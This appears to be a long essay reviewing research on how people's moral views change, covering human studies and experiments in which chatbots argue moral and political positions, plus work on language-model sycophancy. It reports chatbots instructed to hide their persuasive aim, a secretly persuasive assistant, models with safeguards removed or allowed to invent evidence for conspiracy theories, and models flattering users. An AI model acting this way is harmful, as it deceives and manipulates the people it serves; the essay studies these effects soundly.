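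Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether more time to think would make philosophers' judgments less biased. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also tested a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which people's choices depend on whether the options describe how many will live or how many will die. The delay didn't reduce this framing effect or the effect of the order in which cases were presented. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on the very issue, were no less affected than the rest.

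Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses a later test of five biases, in which expert ethicists showed some of the biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Joshua Knobe points out on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that newer research has overturned the idea that irrelevant circumstances, such as sitting at a dirty desk, can radically change a person's moral judgements. The order of cases may matter more because an earlier case gives people something to compare the next one with. Someone who has just condemned the push notices the relevant fact that the switch also kills a man. But people who see the switch first often don't make the same comparison when they reach the push.

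### Defending an answer they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold their moral positions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. A lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones.

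Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just stated. Participants were somewhat less likely to miss a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Overall, they were about as likely to miss a reversed principle as a reversed view on a current issue, although politically active people were more likely to notice reversals on current issues.

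These people may have argued for new positions without any change in their terminal values. One of the principles was about whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. Someone who cares about both could argue sincerely for either answer, and may never have settled how to weigh them. The results therefore don't show that these people had no moral values. The experimenters explained the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the new positions would have lasted.

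The results show that a fluent defence of a principle is poor evidence that the person has long held it, or even that they chose it a few minutes ago. The results also pose a problem for Haidt's account. Hall and colleagues argue that if a strong gut feeling produces a moral verdict, the reversed statements should have felt wrong and more people should have noticed.

### One counterexample against a principle

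In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) got people to revise a general principle by showing them one case. Participants strongly endorsed the utilitarian principle that the right thing to do is whatever produces the best overall result. They then considered a surgeon who could save several patients by killing one healthy person for the organs. An overwhelming majority thought the surgeon should not do it. Participants agreed less with the principle afterwards, and the change lasted at least several hours.

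Here, participants revised a principle and kept the case judgement that conflicted with it. It is less clear whether the principle was basic. Some participants may have accepted it only because saving more people is usually a good way to respect everyone's life. If so, they corrected a derived rule. Others may never have meant it to cover murder, in which case they corrected their description of their values without changing the values themselves. Even that would count as productive, since people learned that two of their commitments conflicted and could say why they had changed one of them.

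Together with the order effects among philosophers, the result suggests that people revise their general principles to fit their judgements about cases more easily than the reverse. In terms of the formal model of reflective equilibrium, they behave as if being faithful to their case judgements matters more than being faithful to their principles. Someone who wants to change another person's principle may therefore do better with a vivid case than with a rival principle. But much of the evidence comes from stories about killing one person to save several, which almost everyone already reacts to strongly, and people may hold to their principles more firmly in less extreme cases.

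### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

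The researchers also had records of what 495 of the students bought on campus. Before the class, 52% of meal-sized purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reported no sign of a return to old habits in the two months of available data. The purchase records make this study much stronger than one based on questionnaires alone, because students did not know anyone was looking at their purchases and so had little reason to change their lunch just to please a teacher.

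In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) gave 730 students James Rachels's "basic argument" for vegetarianism, followed by a discussion. Half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The students again bought less meat. Jalil and colleagues (2020) found a similar drop after a talk mostly about meat's effects on the climate and health.

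Nobody has established which part of the class changed students' behaviour. After the first study, Scientific American reported that the researchers disagreed about whether the argument or the video mattered more. The discussion might also have had an effect by showing students that their classmates disapproved of meat. If so, some students were conforming to their classmates and using the argument to justify the change.

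Even if the argument caused the entire effect, it probably did not change a terminal value. Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which nearly every student would have accepted before the class. He then adds facts about farms and claims that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason. A student who stops buying chicken has most likely learned a fact or applied an old principle to a new case. The claim about taste is different because it concerns how much an animal's pain counts against a person's pleasure. Some students may have changed that weight, but researchers cannot use receipts to tell them apart from students who had never thought about where chicken comes from.

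A longer course can affect several opinions at once. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) studied students' views on issues such as abortion and eating meat. Students who came to rely less on intuition were more likely to change their views, while those who deliberated more became more confident. The two effects were separate, so a course that teaches people to produce more reasons could leave them surer of what they already thought. These are correlations, however, and an argument that persuaded a student to give up an old opinion might also have made that student trust intuition less.

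### Experiments that aimed at values

Milton Rokeach tried to change terminal values directly by giving students feedback on how they ranked their values. He showed them that their peers put freedom at the top and equality much lower. According to Brown (1972), *Attitude Change and Values*, he told them this ranking meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for other people. He added that opponents of civil rights had the largest gap between the two values. The students went on to rank equality higher than a control group did, and Rokeach still found a difference more than a year later. They were also more likely to respond to a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, inviting them to join.

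This is the strongest evidence in the older literature that a short message can change how much people value something. It combined a rating of a terminal value, a long delay and behaviour that required some sacrifice. The argument itself was weaker than its results, because a person who ranks freedom above equality might care passionately about everyone's freedom and think that equal incomes matter less. Only someone who took "equality" to mean equal rights would be inconsistent in the way Rokeach described. Other students may have ranked equality higher because they didn't want to resemble opponents of civil rights, which would be a response to shame more than to a reason.

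Brown tested two other versions of the message. One had no effect, while the other raised students' ranking of equality over six weeks but did not change their attitudes to civil rights. If equality had really become more important to these students, they would probably have cared more about at least some policies that promote it, so they may have changed little more than their ranking.

In 1979, Rokeach tested the method on television with Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube. Three stations in eastern Washington state showed their half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, at the same time. The actor Ed Asner and a co-presenter told viewers how Americans ranked various values and invited them to think about what they could learn about themselves from their own rankings. The programme aimed to make viewers rank equality and "a world of beauty", which stood for concern about the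 environment, more highly. People who watched without interruption later ranked these values higher than non-viewers did, and gave more money when organizations working for related causes asked for it. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may have been easier to persuade than those who turned it off. The researchers' comparison with a city that did not receive the programme only partly addresses this problem.

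Argument can also weaken people's commitment to a value. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had people read a message against the value of equality. Those who had first worked out reasons for equality were less persuaded by it than those who had not. The researchers' explanation is that people treat values as truisms, which they accept without ever having needed to defend them. This explanation fits terminal values well, because people who value equality for its own sake may have little to say when asked why, and a critic with arguments can then weaken their commitment. The result doesn't show whether the reasons people prepared were good ones.

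More recent research suggests that deliberate attempts to change values can work, at least modestly. *Do values change after major life events?*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 35 studies, found small changes on average, but interventions aimed at values produced medium-sized changes in how much people valued status and success, and in how much they valued the welfare of other people and nature. The change from education was small. These averages are based on ratings, so they don't separate people who found a good reason to care more about others from people who learned what they were expected to say.

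### Appeals to values the listener already has

Political campaigners usually want votes or policy changes, which don't require changing anyone's terminal values. The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied moral reframing, which is arguing for a policy by appealing to values the listener already holds. In experiments published in 2013, conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading a message that described pollution as contaminating something pure. A more familiar message about the duty to prevent harm did not have this effect.

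Feinberg and Willer extended the method to other issues in 2015. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals were more supportive of military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. When the researchers asked people to write arguments that would persuade the other side, most appealed to their own values, and fewer than one in ten appealed to the other side's.

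The messages in all these experiments applied a value people already held to a new issue. A conservative who starts to support cleaner rivers because filth disgusts him cares about purity as much as before. Such an argument is productive if the connection between the value and the issue is sound. Pollution does contaminate water, so he can check his reason and keep it. It is less clear why same-sex couples' patriotism should affect their right to marry, since unpatriotic opposite-sex couples can marry too. A reader who noticed this might withdraw his support. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read the messages, before most of them would have had a chance to notice.

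Door-to-door campaigners developed a slower method called deep canvassing. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in Miami in 2015, with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. The canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The canvassers talked with a control group about recycling. Deep canvassing reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months.

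Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments in 2020, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. In one experiment, canvassers who gave only arguments for more inclusive immigration policies had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes changed for at least four months. The effect was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd.

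That comparison is discouraging for anyone who expects arguments to work by themselves, though the stories probably gave voters reasons as well. A man who remembers how it felt to be shunned by his classmates may not have connected that feeling with immigrants before. He already thought such treatment was unfair, and the conversation led him to apply that judgement to them too. The visit to the military hospital worked in a similar way, by making a consequence easier to imagine. The canvassers' patience may also have helped because people who expect a lecture get defensive. It is easier to reconsider an opinion in front of someone who has just told an embarrassing story about her own life.

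## Experiments in which AI systems argue with people about morality

A language model will generally argue for whichever side its instructions name with the same patience and fluency, whereas a human canvasser usually believes in the cause. Researchers can therefore have the same model argue for opposite moral views with different people, randomly assigning who hears which view, and compare the results. Most have measured people's judgements about particular cases or their opinions about policies, as psychologists did in the older experiments. One team came closer to measuring terminal values by estimating how much people's verdicts depended on moral rules and how much on outcomes.

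### Two inclinations behind one verdict

Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care strongly about the rule against killing, or may care little about the five. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a method for telling these motives apart, called process dissociation. It uses 20 dilemmas. In ten, a harmful act produces the best overall outcome, so the rule against harm conflicts with concern for outcomes. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify the harm, so both considerations count against it.

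The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's verdict with probability U, the utilitarian inclination. When it doesn't, the rule against harm decides with probability D, the deontological inclination. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. The chances that the person rejects the harm are then

when both considerations condemn it: U + (1 − U) × D

when only the rule condemns it: (1 − U) × D

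Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose Nora rejects the harm in 8 of the 10 dilemmas where the rule and the outcomes both count against it, and in 5 of the 10 where they conflict. Her U is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and her D is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. After talking to a chatbot, she rejects the harm in 9 and 3 dilemmas respectively. Her U doubles to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while her D barely changes, at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. On this model, she gives outcomes more influence and cares about the rule about as much as before. Someone who looked only at the conflicting dilemmas would conclude that she cared less about the rule, because she broke it more often.

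U measures how much a person's verdicts depend on the outcome in the story, whatever the reason. Someone who doubts that killing one patient would save the others will reject the harm in both kinds of dilemma and get a low U, though they may care about outcomes as much as anyone. A chatbot that persuaded them to accept the story's assumptions would raise their U without changing their values.

### A chatbot for duties and a chatbot for consequences

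Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and one that reasoned from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged it again. Each person had about 50 exchanges in total. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The table gives average scores, standardized so that zero is the average for the whole study.

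| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for, and neither significantly weakened the other inclination. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. A gap of 0.90 means that the average member of one group scored higher than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

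This study had no group without a chatbot, so it can show how the two chatbots' effects differed but not how much of each change came from judging the dilemmas a second time. The second study, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, users of the consequences chatbot had a higher utilitarian inclination (by 0.67 standard deviations) and about the same deontological inclination. Users of the duty chatbot had a higher deontological inclination (by 0.77) but a lower utilitarian inclination (by 0.75). In both studies, then, the consequences chatbot seems to have made people give more weight to outcomes without giving less to the rule. The duty chatbot had the equivalent effect only in the first study, because in the second it made people less responsive to outcomes as well as more attached to the rule.

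These effects are large, but they may not all reflect changed values. People gave each verdict right after discussing that dilemma, so someone who simply followed the chatbot's advice 20 times would get the same scores as someone whose priorities had changed. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so people could also have remembered some of their answers. New dilemmas would have tested whether they had learned to weigh rules and outcomes differently.

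### From dilemmas to policies

The second study did include new questions, about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. People imagined that their local government was considering each policy, and rated their agreement with it and their willingness to vote for it from 1 to 7. Lyu and colleagues estimated each chatbot's indirect effects on these ratings by multiplying its effect on an inclination by the relation between that inclination and the ratings. The duty chatbot, through its effect on deontological inclination, lowered agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimate was a drop of 0.52 points in agreement with freedom of choice on abortion. The consequences chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

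Only the first of the two multiplied numbers comes from an experiment. The second is a correlation, because nobody assigned people their inclinations at random, and those most attached to moral rules may have disliked the policies for other reasons, such as religion. The indirect effect also covers only one way the duty chatbot could have changed people's views of abortion, so it doesn't establish how much the chatbot changed those views overall.

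The estimates point to less support for compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia, torturing terrorists and banning private gun ownership, and it is hard to name a duty that condemns all four. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern, on the theory that people who worry about breaking moral rules avoid endorsing anything new. All four policies were proposed changes. If that theory explains the results, the chatbot made people more cautious about acting rather than more committed to any particular duty, and the same people might also have opposed repealing a gun ban.

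### Stricter and more lenient judgements of single acts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used shorter conversations and simpler cases. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. On a scale from 1 to 9, each rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. Four of the conversations were about the act they had just rated, and the other four were about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

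The chatbot had instructions to present itself as neutral and hide its aim. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 people discussed acts for which it urged strictness, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations.

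Because the first rating determined the direction of persuasion, part of the shift could be regression to the mean. An unusually low rating is often low partly by chance, so the same person will probably give a higher one next time even if nobody argues with them. The average for the neutral conversations can hide this, because falls in high ratings cancel out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral cases by first rating too. Neither half's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. By the follow-up, however, high ratings in the neutral cases had fallen significantly without any persuasion, while ratings after the lenient conversations had stayed about the same since the first session. The difference between the two groups had therefore narrowed. This weakens the claim that the chatbot's influence grew over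 the two weeks, though some of that influence may well have lasted.

Another possible explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that any conversation that made people consider both sides would have moved extreme ratings toward the middle. The chatbot never urged a strict person to be stricter or a lenient person to be more lenient, and the comparison conversations were about something else. A neutral discussion of the same act would have tested this explanation.

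People rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing and no less likable than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but someone can notice such an attempt and still find the chatbot no more convincing than one that chats about pets.

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the experiment measured people's judgments of eight acts, each described in one sentence. To encourage leniency, the instructions suggested bringing up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who came to imagine that the manager's relative had been ill all year might condemn the promotion less but care about fairness just as much. The conversations had only a brief and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, which also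 suggests that the change was fairly narrow.

### Advice with good reasons, bad reasons and none

An adviser can change someone's mind by giving a good reason, or the person may just defer, adopting the view because the adviser recommends it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

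The first two experiments varied the adviser. In one, 189 people in Britain read advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to the model or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice made people's answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than unselfish advice did. The attribution made no detectable difference, though people considered the philosopher more reliable. In the other, 490 people first tried out a chatbot that gave either sensible answers or useless ones, such as telling a user with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated the useless version far lower, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their answers about as much as the sensible version's did.

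The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. The chatbot recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. It gave some of them sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for, and for others it only restated the situation. It told a third group that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale. The sensible reasons persuaded people no better than the bare recommendation, which moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. Sebastian Krügel's team independently found that adding a justification did not make advice about a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

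Deference is a plausible explanation, but people may also have supplied their own reasons. The uses of an extra $100 are obvious, so the recommendation and a reminder of both prices could have led people to think of the same points the chatbot made to the other group. Still, the result shows that the stated reasons added little. A user who repeats a chatbot's argument afterwards may have changed their mind before reading it, much as people in the Swedish park defended answers they had never given.

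### Why people argue back less

Landes and colleagues had people read finished advice, but in a conversation people can also object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether they do. Geoff Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote the replies for both groups and argued against each participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI has no real opinions, or that its position is fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

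The topics were questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. People may defend a moral conviction more firmly, even against something they think they can't persuade. But the mechanism would matter if it also applies to moral arguments. When Eric objects to Jane, he finds out whether his objection has an answer. If he doesn't bother to raise it with a chatbot, he may accept a conclusion he had good reason to reject.

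This fits two results that otherwise seem to conflict. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which a written message was equally persuasive whether or not a label named an AI or a human expert as its author. Readers can't argue with the author of a written message in either case, so Tomaino's mechanism doesn't apply. But it is probably not the only mechanism. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes people who were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had sent it.

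In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and led people to push back more. Since ChatGPT was correcting an error, the warning also made the conversations less productive by leading people to resist good arguments.

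### Information and what it can reach

In experiments on politics, what a chatbot says seems to affect its persuasiveness a good deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covers hundreds of British political issues and identifies the amount of information a chatbot gives as a main driver of persuasion. Talking with a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. About two fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

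The same group later compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The AI was more persuasive, mainly because it supplied more information. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, coached experts did as well as it did. Voter experiments also suggest that supplying information makes AI persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) attributes chatbots' success to the number of claims they make for a candidate's policies, and PsyPost reports that their effect fell by more than half when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

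Facts probably matter so much here, when sensible reasons added nothing in the laptop dilemma, because voters often don't know what a candidate proposes or what a policy would cost, while everyone who read about the laptop already knew everything relevant. If reasons persuade when they contain something new, information should matter least in a dispute about a basic moral principle, where the two sides may already agree on every fact. Deference could then explain more of the persuasion.

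Some successful moral persuasion doesn't change people's terminal values. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans about personal decisions. It wrote eight sentences for every two of theirs, agreed with people more often, and recommended particular vegan brands. Those recommendations might lead someone already uneasy about meat to change their diet by making shopping easier. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots used moral reframing. Their appeals to economic stability and national strength shifted some people's views on policy, but people with strong views were more likely to resist or to move the other way. As in the earlier experiments with human writers, the appeals applied values that people already held.

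### Whether truth has an advantage

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 3,996 Americans responded more to true information than to false information. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

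| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

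When the chatbot was not instructed to be accurate, it changed people's beliefs about as much, on average, by promoting a theory as by arguing against it. In the first two experiments, people even rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Corrections also more than reversed the increase in false belief. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points.

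When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest, it promoted the theory but was less persuasive than before. It still raised belief somewhat, because a chatbot can mislead people by selecting true statements and leaving out their context.

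*Just the Facts* (2026), which reports follow-up experiments on such conversations, points out that people often rated a statement that included the evidence they had given for the theory. A lower rating might therefore mean only that they had given up that evidence, while still believing the theory. The same applies to moral arguments. If Jane refutes Eric's claim about nutrition, he may become less sure of his argument for eating meat without becoming any less sure that eating meat is permissible.

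### Whether a basic value allows a similar safeguard

The accuracy instruction helped because someone other than the chatbot could check its claims, and because the facts mostly favoured one side. Neither condition holds for a basic moral principle. The duty chatbot and the consequences chatbot could both have said only true things about every dilemma and still have moved people's judgments in opposite directions. Ruth and Daniel agreed about everything their act would do and disagreed only about how much worse killing is than letting die. Accurate facts about the act would not make a chatbot arguing for Daniel's view of that difference switch sides, the way GPT-4o did when it was meant to promote a conspiracy theory.

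A developer could instruct a model to argue only for true moral principles. A moral realist would find the instruction meaningful, but there is no agreed list of such principles to check the model's arguments against. The model would have to rely on the moral views it acquired in training. For an anti-realist, the closest equivalent is an instruction to argue only for what the user would accept after careful reflection. The model would then have to predict what the user would accept, and that prediction is hard to test because the user would be reflecting partly on the model's own arguments.

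Consistency is easier to check. A model could be required to argue only from principles it would also apply to similar cases. This would rule out some tricks, such as appealing to individual rights on one issue and dismissing them on the next. But many consistent positions would remain, as they did in Freivogel's simulations.

A rule against leaving things out would help more. It could require the model to present the strongest consideration on the other side, including any principle that would let users keep the judgement the model is arguing against. This would have protected Clara from an interlocutor who withheld the fifth sentence about the trolley. It would also limit persuasion by selectively presenting true statements. But even after seeing every consideration, the user would still have to decide how much each one counts, and the rule doesn't address that.

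These safeguards can therefore remove some bad ways of winning a moral argument. But they don't give better principles an advantage over worse ones, whereas the accuracy instruction gave true claims about conspiracies an advantage.

### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

In almost all of these experiments, people talked with a chatbot whose purpose was to persuade them. Joshua Kalla, one of the political scientists who tested deep canvassing, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), he randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

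Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, or from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't make people sit through a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and reaches a similar conclusion, that AI systems are extremely persuasive in studies but there is no sign of comparable effects outside them.

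The result probably reflects a lack of opportunity to persuade users more than their resistance to persuasion. A topic such as an economic policy may rarely come up while someone is asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Moral questions, which Kalla did not test, might come up more often, for example when a user describes a quarrel with a parent. His figure for an open conversation is more relevant to people who ask a chatbot directly whether they should keep a promise, since they have chosen to have the conversation. His experiment suggests that hidden influence on a topic users seldom raise has a very small effect, even over two months.

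AI persuades some people more easily than others. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that many people stayed close to their initial opinions through repeated conversations, and that those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI changed their views more, in either direction, while frequent users changed theirs less.

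Persuasion can change people's behaviour as well as their attitudes, but the size of the change in attitudes doesn't predict the change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The models and conversation styles that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A large shift on a moral scale might likewise have little effect on how people act.

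### Success in opposite directions

In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, the duty chatbot raised people's deontological inclination by 0.83 standard deviations, and the consequences chatbot raised their utilitarian inclination by 0.84. Someone who gives outcomes more weight after talking to the consequences chatbot may wonder whether this change of mind is evidence that outcomes deserve more weight.

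Probability gives a way to answer. When Nora learns that she has moved toward the view the chatbot argued for, she should multiply the odds that this view is the better one by

P(she moves, given that the view is better) / P(she moves, given that the view is worse)

If the chatbot would have moved her just as easily toward the worse view, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay the same. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot without safeguards moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, and 7% when it argued for one. If most of the theories were false, a shift that large is about 2.3 times as likely to be toward the truth as away from it. With that ratio, someone who started out undecided about which side was right could become roughly 70% confident that the shift was in the right direction.

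Researchers could work out that ratio because they had independent evidence about which theories were false. To do the same for duties and consequences, they would first have to know which view was better, and they can't learn that from an imbalance in persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, a chatbot arguing that something had not gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 points, and one arguing that it had gone too far moved them by 0.38 in the opposite direction. The first side may have had the better case, or people may have started with opinions that left more room to move that way. Even a chatbot that wasn't trying to steer anyone changed opinions compared with a control group.

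Nora's new view may still be right, and the chatbot's arguments may still be good. She may have neglected outcomes before, and someone who talked to the duty chatbot may have neglected promises and rights, so both could have improved their thinking while moving in opposite directions. Nora's change of view doesn't show whether her thinking improved. To find out, she has to examine the arguments and ask whether they included something she had missed and whether she would still accept them after hearing the duty chatbot's reply.

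It also isn't evidence of convergence. People who talked to the same chatbot did not end up closer to one another. The spread of deontological scores in the duty group was about the same after the discussions, and the spread of utilitarian scores in the consequences group grew. The two groups started with nearly identical averages and ended almost a standard deviation apart on each inclination, and neither group had heard the other chatbot's case.

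## Whether AI systems hold moral positions under argument

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers chose which side the chatbot would argue. But a user who asks a chatbot whether eating meat is wrong gets whatever answer its training produces, and may then argue back. The chatbot should change its answer if the user gives it a good reason, but not if the user only expresses disappointment. Researchers can study this without deciding whether a language model believes anything. They treat its moral position as the answer it tends to give, and check how that answer changes as they vary the rest of the conversation.

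### Where the answers come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which includes arguments on every side of most moral questions. Developers then train it on sample requests paired with suitable responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually follows, in which they adjust the model toward responses that people liked better than the alternatives. Each stage can affect the model's moral answers. For example, if most sample responses to people describing a family quarrel begin with sympathy, the model will probably begin that way too.

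Training can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier position. Many researchers blamed preference training, since people often prefer responses that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology the model supported. The models took the user's side about 72% of the time after the first stage, 80% to 92% after fine-tuning, and 92% to 94% once finished. Across three such tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, though larger commercial models may differ. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) found that the data developers use for preference training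 do reward sycophantic responses, so preference training may help preserve sycophancy that a model already has.

### The same quarrel described differently

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 of these posts, along with rewritten versions. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models contradicted themselves 4% to 13% of the time on identical text. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%.

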